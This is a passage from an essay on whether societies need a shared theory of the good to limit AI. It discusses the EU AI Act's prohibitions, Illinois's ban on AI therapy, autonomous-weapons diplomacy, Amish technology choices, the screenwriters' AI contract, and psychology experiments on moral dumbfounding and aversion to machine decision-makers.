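- manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause them significant harm;
- exploiting their age, disability or poverty in such ways;
- scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated matters, or out of proportion to what they did;
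- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
- building face-recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer someone's race, politics, religion or sexuality;
- identifying people in public places by their faces or other biometric data in real time for the police, with some exceptions.

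The Act's recitals, the numbered reasons at the beginning of a European law, state that such practices contradict the Union's values of human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law. A Kantian and a Catholic can both accept the word "dignity" while meaning different things by it. The recitals also give narrower reasons: officials should judge people on what they have done, not on a prediction, and people who feel that cameras are constantly identifying them may stay away from demonstrations. Most of these reasons are right-first, because they concern what governments and companies owe individuals. None of them requires a list of the goods that make up a human life.

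The rule about live identification is partly a compromise. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to ban the practice completely, while national governments wanted to let their police use it. The final text allows police to use it, with safeguards, for finding missing people, finding suspects in certain serious crimes, and preventing terrorist attacks.

The recitals give two different reasons for the rule about emotions. The first is doubt that the technology works, since people express feelings differently in different cultures and situations. The second is that employers and schools have power over the people they would be watching. Greater accuracy would weaken the first objection but strengthen the second, because a manager who really could tell that an employee was bored or afraid would have even more power over her. Legislators did not have to decide which reason mattered more, since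 both supported the ban, but they will have to if the technology improves. An agreement that leaves out the theory can therefore break down because of a technical advance, even though no member's moral views have changed.

These prohibitions have applied only since February 2025, so it is too early to tell how well they will last. A company that violates them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission has published guidelines with many examples of what each prohibition does and doesn't cover, so officials who apply the Act will reason from clear cases, much as Jonsen and Toulmin recommend.

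The Act allows AI in courts but classifies many judicial uses as high-risk. One of its recitals states that AI may support judges but must not replace them. This is close to the right to a human decision that Ober and Tasioulas propose.

### Illinois and the unlicensed therapist

Illinois went further than the European Union on therapy. A law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in August 2025 requires a licensed professional to conduct any therapy offered in the state. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and keeping notes. They may not let it talk to clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions on its own, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Ruder's 2026 list of states with such laws still includes Illinois.

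The legislators reached this rule much as a casuist would, by comparing a new case with clear ones. Illinois already punished people who practised therapy without a licence, and the new law describes unregulated AI as another unqualified provider. It exempts self-help materials, peer support and religious counselling. The law therefore treats an AI psychotherapist like an unlicensed therapist rather than a self-help book. A company that sells a companion program and avoids the word "therapy" will argue that its product is more like the book.

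Supporters of the Illinois law mostly talked about safety, particularly about chatbots that had encouraged people in distress to harm themselves. Yet the law makes no exception for a program that trials have shown to be safe. Some legislators may think the state should license such a program when one exists, while others may think a person in despair should have a human to talk to, however good the program is. Both groups could vote for the same law in 2025 because no program yet qualified for a licence. The objector who began with a bare verdict about the AI psychotherapist has got what she wanted in Illinois, but she can't assume the legislators who voted for the law agree with her.

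### Autonomous weapons

The AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use only for military purposes, including the machines that many people feel most certain should not be used. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called machines that can take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant" and wants a treaty to prohibit them. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution that expressed concern about such weapons and arranged further talks, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

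Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without producing a ban. They work under a convention whose members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty. Several of the countries with the most advanced weapons don't want binding rules, because they expect autonomous weapons to be useful and suspect that their rivals will build them anyway. Governments also disagree about how much control a person must have over an attack.

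A shared moral theory would probably not remove the main obstacle to limiting autonomous weapons. A Kantian can object that a machine cannot respect the person it kills, and a utilitarian can object that these weapons will make wars easier to start. Enough people already support limits, but the governments that would have to give something up do not. The National Commission was in a much stronger position because the US government paid for much of the research and could refuse to fund anyone who broke the rules.

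According to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the United States and China have since agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He described the agreement on 20 November, after the two presidents had met in Shenzhen (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that month that the agreement appeared in none of the written statements released after the talks. In China's account, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", a broader and even vaguer phrase, as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

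If Bessent is right, two governments with very different official philosophies have accepted the same sentence. Their agreement is abstract, like agreement on freedom of speech, and so far they have not published any particular cases. A pilot who picks each target after reading a computer's advice is clearly involved in the decision. A general who releases a swarm of drones to hunt by themselves for a week is hardly involved in what they hit. An officer who has a few seconds to approve each target that a system like Maven suggests is somewhere in between, and armies will probably use AI this way most often. Until the two governments say whether such an officer counts as involved, nobody will be able to tell whether either has broken the agreement.

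## Communities and trades that decide which technologies to use

Woodward suggested that people who share a way of life could set their own rules about technology while the wider debate continues. The Amish, who share a religion, have done this for more than a century. Hollywood screenwriters share a trade but not a religion, yet in 2023 they went on strike partly over AI and won limits on how studios may use it. If a group needs a theory of the good before it can refuse a technology, refusal should be much easier for the Amish than for the screenwriters.

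### How an Amish district decides

*Amish Workarounds* (Ems, 2014) reports that some Amish people use rollerblades, motorboats, solar panels and business websites, though many outsiders think the Amish reject all new technology. The sociologist Donald Kraybill told Illinois Public Media that the United States has 40 Amish affiliations, which often reach different conclusions about what will help or harm a community.

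According to Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, the Amish usually decide which technologies to use by church district, a congregation of roughly sixteen to twenty households. Each district has an *Ordnung*, a set of agreed rules of life that is rarely written down. Members review it twice a year before communion. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote, though only men lead the church. A bishop cannot decide for the others, but he manages the agenda, so he can delay a change or ignore one that is gradually taking hold. Elizabethtown College describes the Ordnung as applying the biblical principle of separation from the world to daily life. Among the Old Order Amish, it forbids owning cars or televisions, or taking electricity from the public grid.

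Amish people often try a device before their church rules on it. MIT Technology Review reports that bishops allow such experiments, and Nolt says that people who push the limits for months or years may eventually have to pull back. Meanwhile, other members can see how the device affects those using it. Wetmore (2007) argues in *Amish Technology* that the Amish choose tools that promote humility, equality and simplicity, and also use technology to distinguish themselves from outsiders. Peaceful Societies, a website that summarises the study, quotes a minister as saying that the Amish ask how an invention will affect them "as a people, as a community, as a church".

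Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s and disconnected them in 1910, after gossip on the lines led to a series of quarrels. Telephones were still useful at times, so families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. Some Amish shops now advertise the half-hour each morning when the owner will be standing beside the phone. When Howard Rheingold (1999), reporting for *Wired*, asked why people didn't put a phone in the house, an Amish man replied that they didn't want to become people who interrupt a family conversation because a phone is ringing.

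Many Amish rules depend on where a device is and who controls it. A man may hire a driver but not own a car, and a shopkeeper may rent a building with electric lights but not install them at home. Nolt explains that giving up ownership is meant to keep people dependent on others, because the Amish think the main danger of technology is that it makes individuals self-sufficient. Limits are strictest in schools and loosest at building sites far from home. Many workshops run their tools on compressed air from a diesel engine, and one minister observed that nobody has yet found a way to run a television on compressed air.

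The Amish have found mobile phones harder to decide about. Amish builders began using them in the 1990s on sites without landlines, and the phones might have spread quietly if they had not gained access to the internet, which was already taboo. In 2014 an Amish businessman told young people in Lancaster that nobody makes consistently good choices alone, and that a private phone isolates people from the wisdom of others. He objected partly because he thought phones would weaken the community's ability to make any decision, including whether to use them.

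In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes one settlement's "black-box phone", which connects an ordinary telephone to the mobile network and draws its power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. A building crew shares it, everyone can hear the conversation, and it is deliberately awkward to carry. Ems also met many people who owned mobile phones although their churches had a rule against them, and regards this as freedom to adapt rather than hypocrisy. If so, the rules alone are a poor guide to what members think is wrong.

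### Amistics

In the novel *Seveneves* (2015), Neal Stephenson coined the word "Amistics" for the choices a culture makes about which technologies to use. Every culture in the novel makes such choices, often without noticing, and the Amish stand out for making them consciously.

Boyd applied the idea to AI in *Why We Need Amistics for AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024). He thinks AI companies claim to speak for all humanity and many of their critics for the oppressed, but neither can tell a particular family or school what to do. He wants communities to decide what kind of life they are aiming for, then choose the uses of AI that serve it. He also proposes that researchers build several AI systems, each expressing the wisdom of one tradition, such as Orthodox Judaism or classical liberalism. A chatbot would decline to answer certain moral questions until the user specified a tradition.

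The Amish are an awkward model for that last proposal, because anyone building an "Amish AI" would have to choose among 40 affiliations, and then among districts that disagree about how far a telephone should be from the kitchen. They are a better model for accepting some uses of a technology and refusing others, an option people miss if they ask only whether the technology is good or bad. A town might, for instance, allow the AI psychotherapist in a room at the clinic, where a nurse is nearby and each visit ends, but discourage people from keeping it on their phones.

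Boyd says that a community must know who it is before it can know what it wants from AI, but the families in Lancaster County installed their telephones first and learned what they wanted from the quarrels that followed. Boyd doesn't quite follow his own order either. He tells all his readers that "we" should completely ban lethal autonomous weapons, without first asking which tradition they belong to. Most of them may well agree, but if so, people can share this judgement before they have settled who they are. Boyd does see that the superintendent of a public school district may answer to too many people to have one coherent view of what education is for, which is the objection from pluralism on a small scale.

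### Whether the Amish have a theory of the good

The good-first view has an obvious explanation for why the Amish can refuse technologies. Newport, in *Approach Technology Like the Amish*, says that they are clear about what they value and judge new devices by their effect on those values. They believe that a faithful Christian gives up self to God, the church and other people, and they accept human limits as part of this. A bishop told Nolt that people were not designed to work around the clock, and that a farmer has to stop when his horse gets tired but can keep going with a tractor. Without this substantive account of how a person should live, the Amish would have no reason to regard self-sufficiency as a danger.

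A defender of the judgement-first view can reply that the Amish have a way of life but no systematic theory. Scholars disagree about this. *Writing an Amish Theology* reports that most of the literature follows Kraybill in holding that the Amish lack a formal theology, though the historian John Oyer conceded in 1993 that they have at least an implicit one. Districts that share the same faith also reach opposite decisions about the same phone, so the faith leaves a great deal open. Some of their reasons need no theology. For example, Levi, a woodworker mentioned in Peaceful Societies (2017), objects that people who only look things up on the internet aren't thinking.

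Part of this dispute is about what counts as a theory. Snell asked only for a "thick" account of what human beings are for, and the Amish have one. Woodward asked for an objective list of goods to settle which innovations make a society better, and Amish districts show little sign of consulting one. The telephone case fits a view between the two. The Amish of Lancaster County already believed in humility and community when they installed their telephones, so these beliefs weren't enough for them to foresee the trouble. But the beliefs may explain why they thought quarrels were a good enough reason to give the telephones up.

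To decide between the two readings, a researcher would have to interview members of several districts separately before they ruled on a new device, such as an AI program that answers customers' letters. The researcher would ask whether they would allow it and why, and ask again after the vote. If members agreed about the program but gave different religious reasons, or found their reasons only afterwards, they would resemble Toulmin's commissioners, which would support the judgement-first reading. If members who understood self-surrender differently also voted differently, and changed their votes when persuaded to change their views on doctrine, that would support the good-first reading. The most revealing case would be a device that doctrine seemed to permit but that caused trouble in practice, because members would have to revise either the doctrine or the verdict.

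Interviews about past decisions can't establish how the Amish made them, since people tend to make their reasons neater in hindsight. Even an ideal study would show only how the Amish reach their judgements, not whether those judgements are correct or whether someone without their faith could know the same things.

### The screenwriters' agreement

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents people who write for film and television. In 2023 it asked the studios to agree that AI would not write or rewrite scripts. They refused and offered annual meetings about technology instead, according to Vice's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI*. After a strike of nearly five months, the two sides signed a contract with a new article on AI. The WGA's 2023 agreement declares that AI is not a writer because it is not a person, and that what it writes is therefore not "literary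 material". The main practical terms follow from this:

- A studio must tell a writer if material it supplies came from generative AI.
- Unpublished AI material cannot reduce the writer's pay or credit. Someone who rewrites an AI screenplay gets at least the full minimum fee for a screenplay, not the lower fee for a rewrite.
- A studio cannot require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write, but it can require one that checks for plagiarism.
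- A writer who wants to use AI needs the studio's consent.
- Each studio must meet the guild at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss how it uses AI.

The guild also reserved the right to argue that studios and AI companies may not train AI on its members' scripts.

The AI terms in the WGA's 2023 contract are weaker than they sound in the union's summary, which states that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material". That is true largely by definition, because the contract doesn't count AI output as literary material. A studio can still generate a script, but it saves little if it then hires a writer to work on it. Grindley, in *A Pyrrhic Victory*, points out that terms meant to curtail AI implicitly assume that people will use it. Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* claims that writers now decide whether and how to use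 AI. This is only partly right, since writers can refuse to use AI but need permission to adopt it.

In April 2026 the WGA renewed its agreement without a strike, after about three weeks of talks (Fortune, 2026). The new agreement runs until May 2030 and keeps the earlier protections. It also requires a studio to notify the guild in writing if it sells an outside company a licence to train a commercial AI system on writers' scripts. If the guild asks, the studio must discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but it doesn't have to pay writers or cancel the licence. The guild's leaders called rescuing the health plan their most significant accomplishment, according to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*.

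Most of the AI terms concern pay and credit, and the WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) introduces the subject as a matter of employment and compensation. Some writers also raised concerns about the work itself. In LAist's *Writers Say AI Terms In WGA Deal Set Guardrails For The Industry*, John Rogers, a member of the guild's board, said that "AI generated work is not creative work". The playwright Oliver Mayer feared that a show run by AI would lose human expression. The screenwriter John August raised both kinds of concern when he complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that AI companies had taken writers' words without permission or payment, and that their programs could imitate a writer's voice.

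Suppose a studio offered every writer the full fee to let a program do the writing. A writer who cared only about money would accept, but one who cared about writing would refuse. The rule against forcing writers to use AI protects the second writer, who can refuse ChatGPT even if her fee would be the same. It also protects jobs. According to Written By, the guild's magazine, the studios were already trying to pile more work onto fewer writers, and AI would have helped them do it. Members could support the rule for either reason, so nobody can infer their motives from the contract.

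The two motives are also harder to separate than they look. Commonweal's *Obsolescence as a Way of Life* (2026) argues that people who worry about AI often fear unemployment itself less than losing the chance to earn a living by work they value. A screenwriter's fee pays her rent and also lets her spend her days pursuing the internal goods of writing.

The writers' success counts against the claim that a group needs a shared theory of the good before it can limit a technology. The studios also signed, and they had their own interests. The contract lets them reject any use of AI that might endanger their copyright. But the writers relied on their power to strike, which people on a waiting list for therapy don't have. They also had a large personal stake, so their judgement about AI doesn't meet the usual conditions for a considered judgement. An Amish builder who gives up his mobile phone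 loses business by it, so his judgement is better evidence in this respect.

### Hidden costs and people who leave

Amish people may stay in their community for reasons unrelated to its rules on technology, so its growth and retention are weak evidence that it chose those rules well. MIT Technology Review reported that the Amish population was doubling every twenty years and that more than 90% of young people accepted baptism. But Ems warns that children get relatively little schooling, medicine is limited, the community strictly enforces gender roles, and shunning can devastate people who are expelled. A nineteen-year-old who has never been to high school, and whose friends and relatives are nearly all Amish, has strong reasons to stay whatever she thinks of the rules about phones.

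Communities can also come to agree because dissenting members leave. In the 1980s, a settlement in northern Indiana quarrelled over kerosene refrigerators, which most members wanted but some church leaders did not. As Ems recounts in the 2014 article, many churches adopted the refrigerators, one conservative bishop lost his position, and a small group left for southern Michigan. People in each place would then have largely agreed about refrigerators, partly because the move had separated those who disagreed.

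The drawbacks of the screenwriters' terms are harder to trace because many would affect people outside the guild, such as a producer who can't afford a film at the minimum fees. According to the WGA's summary of the 2026 terms, a contraction in the industry has reduced the number of writing jobs. Nobody can observe how many jobs there would have been without the limits on AI, so the figures can't show whether the limits saved jobs or discouraged hiring.

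A small group can also refuse a technology more easily than a whole society can, because it can turn to outsiders who have it. The very conservative Swartzentruber Amish of upstate New York will not speak into a telephone, but they ask a neighbour to make calls for them when they need to.

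## Experiments on how far moral judgement depends on theory

Nobody can tell from an Ordnung or a union contract how the people who agreed to it reached their judgements, but experiments can give some evidence of how people judge. Psychologists can control what participants know about a case, ask for a verdict straight away, and then rebut their reasons one at a time to see whether they give up the verdict too.

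### People who cannot say why

Kass thought that people are right to be horrified by incest and by eating human flesh even if nobody can give an adequate argument against them. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, put similar cases to about thirty undergraduates at the University of Virginia. In the best-known story, siblings Julie and Mark sleep together once while on holiday in France. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy the sex, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer played devil's advocate, reminding students who mentioned inbreeding or emotional damage that the story ruled these out. The share of students who thought the siblings had done nothing wrong rose only from 20% at the start to 32% at the end. Many of the others said they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why.

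*The causal cognition of wrong doing* reports that the students also discussed a story about cannibalism and one about a man who steals to save his wife's life. The researchers expected them to reason calmly only about the theft. They also asked the students to drink juice that had touched a sterilised cockroach and to sign away their souls, expecting them to refuse without being able to say why. Jonathan Haidt concluded that moral judgements usually come from a quick feeling and that people look for reasons afterwards.

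This would be awkward for the judgement-first view. Hooker allows that a person who judges without a principle may still be responding to harm or rights, and Williams thinks that "it degrades them" is already a reason. If the students weren't responding to anything of this kind, their verdict on Julie and Mark was more like a dislike of oysters than a judgement made for a reason.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, replied that the students probably had reasons, because they didn't believe the story. The researchers asked 24 students to rate the believability of parts of it from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer and 20 for the claim that nothing bad would come of it.

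Royzman and his co-authors then interviewed 28 students, much as Haidt's team had done. Twenty-one condemned the siblings, and none of the 19 who heard the devil's advocate changed their minds. Fifteen of the 21 chose a statement that they had no strong reason but felt it was wrong, so by Haidt's standard they were dumbfounded. Yet none of the 21 believed the siblings would escape bad consequences. The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressed to drop them, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if nobody had been harmed.

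In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman's team looked for people who had no reason left to condemn the siblings. To qualify, a student had to believe the story's assurances and also hold that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it hurts somebody. Fourteen qualified, and four of them had condemned the siblings. When interviewed, one student changed her verdict and another gave up her principle, which is reflective equilibrium on a small scale. A third said he had only been reporting what most people think, which left one dumbfounded student out of 53.

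People can also condemn an act for the risk it carried. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done wrong. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, asked 238 Americans about a milder version of the story, in which the lovers are cousins. The more likely people thought it was that harm could have resulted, the more wrong they judged the act, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation is partly ambiguous, because people who already think an act is wrong may imagine harms that fit their verdict, and in a second sample disgust predicted the verdict even better than perceived risk did. But Stanley and colleagues also found that drawing people's attention to harms that might have happened made their verdicts harsher, so beliefs about risk do seem to influence the judgement.

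Cillian McHugh, a psychologist at the University of Limerick, has led most of the later replications. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) moved the task to a computer and found that 20% of a college sample and 16% of an online sample admitted to having no reason for their judgement. These rates are well below Haidt's.

In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues then challenged how Royzman's team had decided who had a reason. Suppose Pat doesn't want to go swimming because getting changed is too much effort. A friend adds that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded, and Pat says "exactly!" Pat endorses that reason, but it isn't why Pat decided not to swim. McHugh's team therefore asked people to explain their verdicts in their own words as well. They then offered three answers about Julie and Mark: "there is nothing wrong",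 "it's wrong and I can give a reason", and "it's wrong but I can't think of a reason". The table gives the share who chose the last answer, first among everybody, then excluding those who endorsed a principle about harm or norms, and finally excluding only those who had both endorsed such a principle and stated it themselves.

| Participants | Everybody | Without those who endorsed a principle | Without those who endorsed and stated it |
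|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 18% | 0 of 14 | 8 of 52 (15%) |
| 111 | 19% | 2 of 20 | 9 of 61 (15%) |
| 502 | 18% | 9 of 84 | 52 of 294 (18%) |

About half of the people who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' act had also endorsed one of the principles that supposedly explained why others condemned it. Endorsing a principle is therefore poor evidence that someone is using it.

The last two of these studies included a further test, which is less convincing. The researchers asked whether boxing and contact sports are wrong, and treated people as guided by a concern about harm only if they condemned these too. Hardly anybody did, but Dancy would expect this, because he thinks a feature can count against one act and not against another. Someone who worries about what incest does to a family, but accepts that boxers get hurt, may be noticing a real difference between the cases.

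In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for dumbfounding outside the West, using four stories in each of their main samples. About half of 42 Chinese students and half of 181 Indian participants admitted at least once that they had no reason for their judgement. Among 253 people mostly from the Middle East and North Africa, between 9% and 19% did so on any one story. Indian participants admitted it most often about pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others (26%), and less often about incest (18%). This suggests that dumbfounding isn't limited to disgust. However, the researchers showed only that the rates were above zero, and participants answering carelessly could produce that result because they only had to tick one of three boxes.

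Asking people only why an act is wrong may also have been too narrow. Uhlmann and Zhu found that when someone had done something harmless but offensive, people could justify their judgements of that person's character more easily than their judgements of the act. Someone who can't say what is wrong with an AI psychotherapist may still be able to say why they think badly of a clinic director who sends grieving patients to one to save money.

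The friend who questioned the objector about the AI psychotherapist did much the same as Haidt's devil's advocate. He took it as given that the program works and asked what was left of her objection. Although a philosopher can stipulate that she believes this, a real person may say she accepts it and still expect the program to fail some desperate patient. If so, "I just think it's wrong" is really an objection to how well the program performs, and no theory is needed to explain why that is a reason. But the replications suggest that some people would still object and have no reason to offer. They might be right, but other people then have little reason to take their word for it.

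### Whether philosophers judge more steadily

A defender of the good-first view could accept that untrained judgement is unreliable and recommend theory to improve it. Philosophers are the obvious people to test this on, since they have studied theory. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral puzzles, varying which puzzle came first. The order shifted all the groups' verdicts by similar amounts, and it also influenced which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards.

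In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to give expertise the best chance of making a difference. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, and used versions of the trolley problem, which most philosophers know. In *Switch*, somebody diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and onto a track where it kills one. In *Push*, somebody saves the five by shoving a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. In *Drop*, somebody uses a lever to open a trapdoor that drops the victim into its path. Participants rated *Switch* and either *Push* or *Drop* from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

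*Switch* got an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations, which is medium-sized by psychologists' standards. The average rating for *Push* changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2, or 0.18 standard deviations. As a result, 24% of participants rated the two cases the same when *Switch* came first, and 45% did when it came second. The study was large enough to detect even a small advantage for philosophers, but found none. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the cases the same rose from 26% to 56% when *Switch* came second. This was a larger shift than among other philosophers, though the difference could have been due to chance.

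Wording mattered even more than order. Participants had to choose between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble in a disaster expected to kill several hundred people. When the options were worded in terms of deaths, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble, but only 32% did when the same options were worded in terms of lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. The researchers told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long to answer but were no less affected.

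The order of the cases could reasonably change a newcomer's judgement. Someone who has just condemned *Push* may notice that *Switch* also kills one person to save five, and think again. This defence fits the philosophers less well, because 77% of them already knew these puzzles, and those who did were just as easily swayed. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that "200 people will be saved" may sound like "at least 200", which would make choosing the safe option reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect when the case came second, and it didn't.

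A better objection is that the cases were chosen to be hard. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that order changes verdicts only on acts that people normally accept, and only when they have just considered one that they reject. The small shift for *Push* roughly fits this. So does what Toulmin saw among the commissioners, who were surest about their clearest cases and reasoned from those to less clear ones. What people read a minute earlier is unlikely to change their opinion of the Tuskegee study. The case of the AI psychotherapist is much less clear, and people might judge it more harshly just after thinking about a robot judge.

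The evidence for an effect on principles is also weaker than the evidence for an effect on verdicts. In 2012, 62% of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect after seeing the cases in one order, and 46% after seeing them in the other. This doctrine says that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In the later study the figures were 59% and 62%, so the finding did not replicate. But 32% of the philosophers who had seen *Drop*, against 22% of those who had seen *Push*, said that it was morally better to harm someone face to face than at a distance. This is a problem for reflective equilibrium, because if people adjust their principles to fit verdicts that depend on how the cases were presented, their principles may depend on it too.

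Tobia and two co-authors point out that defending philosophers' intuitions requires showing that they are both different from other people's and better. In their experiments, whether a story was about the reader or somebody else influenced philosophers about as much as it influenced others, but in a different direction, so the philosophers were different but not better. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann found a more favourable result. Their study, described in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested laypeople and expert moral philosophers for five well-known biases. The experts were subject to some of them too, but in some cases did slightly better.

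None of these experiments quite tests whether having a theory makes judgement steadier, because a philosopher can know many theories without believing any of them. Steady judgements can also be wrong. A strict utilitarian would rate *Push* and *Switch* the same in either order, but many people would say the utilitarian is wrong about pushing the hiker. Looking for reasons may also change what people attend to without making them more balanced. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study in which people who thought about reasons for their choices gave more weight to moral norms, but no more to consequences.

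### Objections to machines that decide well

In 2018, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray published nine studies under the title *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*. Participants disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, largely because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. They disliked this even when the decision turned out well. Bigman and Gray then tried limiting the machine to giving advice, describing it as more capable of feeling, and describing it as more expert. Some of these changes reduced the aversion, but it was hard to remove.

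A participant who hears that the machine's patient survived can still think the machine too risky for the next patient. One good outcome does not show that the machine performs well, just as a drunk driver getting home safely does not show that drunk driving is safe. What looks like an objection on principle may therefore be a concern about performance.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that participants thought a human judge fairer than an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI judge gave the litigant a hearing and a decision that people could interpret, and an AI court that did both could seem as fair as a human court that did neither. People's preference for human judges seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether a machine could understand the litigant's point of view.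 This is some evidence against Ober and Tasioulas if they claim that most people already value solidarity from a judge, but not against their claim that people *ought* to value it.

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a 2025 review of 163 studies by Xin Qin and colleagues, found a similar pattern across many kinds of decision. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment, and otherwise they preferred the human. The first condition concerns performance, so this part of the aversion should fade as people come to believe that AI is better. The second is harder to classify, because a patient who wants personal treatment may expect it to work better, or may simply want somebody to treat her as more than a case.

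Experimenters can separate these possibilities by keeping the machine's output the same and changing only what people believe about its source. Matan Rubin and colleagues did this in nine studies with 6,282 participants, reported in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025). Participants described an emotional experience and got a sympathetic reply written by AI, but the researchers labelled some of the replies as human. When participants thought a person had written the reply, they found it more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. The label mattered most when the reply expressed shared feeling and care. Even participants who thought they had heard from a human rated the reply lower if they suspected that AI had helped.

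Better writing could not have removed this difference, because the writing was the same. The result also fits the objector's revised principle about when caring matters. But a consequentialist can describe it as a difference in performance, since a reply that comforts people less is a worse reply. If the comfort depends on the label, a clinic has a motive to lie about who is writing. Most people who have never read Kant can explain why it must not lie as readily as a Kantian can.

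People's responses to moral advice similarly depend on both what the adviser says and who the adviser is. *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), which Gray also co-wrote, found that Americans rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". But in four experiments with 2,604 participants, also published in 2025, Simon Myers and Jim Everett found that people trusted moral advisers less when they knew the advisers were AI. Even people who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human adviser. People also trusted both human and AI advisers less when the advisers reasoned as utilitarians.

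The expectation of future disagreement is a belief about performance that might be mistaken, so Royzman's criticism of Haidt applies to these experiments too. People who read that an AI system decides as well as a doctor may not believe it, just as the students did not believe that Julie and Mark would be fine. Researchers can vary the claim, as in a study of 940 occupations that covered both today's AI and a cheaper AI that outperforms people. They should also ask whether participants believed the claim, and look separately at those who did. Some participants may object on principle without knowing it, because they have never had to imagine a machine that works well.

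### Causes and justifications

If a juror votes to convict a defendant out of dislike for his tattoos, the defendant may still be guilty. The evidence has to settle that, and a psychologist's proof that the juror is prejudiced adds nothing to it. Similarly, someone may condemn an AI psychotherapist out of disgust and still be right.

The psychologist has shown that the juror's vote is weak evidence of whether the defendant is guilty. Experiments on order and wording can likewise show that a moral judgement is weak evidence of what is right. Like the reversal test, they vary something that shouldn't matter and test whether the verdict changes. If a philosopher would have given a different verdict had the questions come in the opposite order, and the order gave her no relevant information, then at least one of the two verdicts is mistaken, and the experimenter doesn't need to know which.

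The participants whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman told to reflect came fairly close to meeting Rawls's conditions for a considered judgement. They knew the facts, had time to think and had nothing to gain. Their verdicts could still be unstable, so a defender of the judgement-first view can't assume that calm and disinterest are enough to make verdicts stable. The participants reflected for only a minute or two, and people who argue about a case for a year, as the National Commission did about research on children, may reach firmer verdicts. But the results are just as much a problem for the view that studying moral theory would have made the participants' verdicts stable.

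An experiment could show that a theory makes moral judgement *more accurate* only if the experimenters already knew the right answers. In hard cases they would have to get those answers from a theory or from somebody's judgement, and the dispute is about which of those to trust. In easy cases nearly everyone already knows the answers, so a theory could improve accuracy only a little.

The objector can still use the experimenters' methods on herself. She could consider a self-help book, then a spider-phobia program, and then the AI psychotherapist, and on another day start with the robot judge. She could also describe the AI psychotherapist once by the patients it helps and once by the patients who never speak to a human being. If her verdict changes with the order or the description, she doesn't yet know what she thinks, and she should wait before asking Illinois to make it law.

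## Surveys on which jobs people would withhold from AI

The person who objects to the AI psychotherapist can test her own verdict by changing the order and wording of a few cases, but she can't learn that way how many people share it, or whether they object to AI in therapy or to AI at work in general. In *Performance or Principle*, Friis and Riley (2025) asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, from clergy to file clerks. They designed their questions to separate objections to how well AI does a job from objections in principle to AI doing it.

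### The same question about two machines

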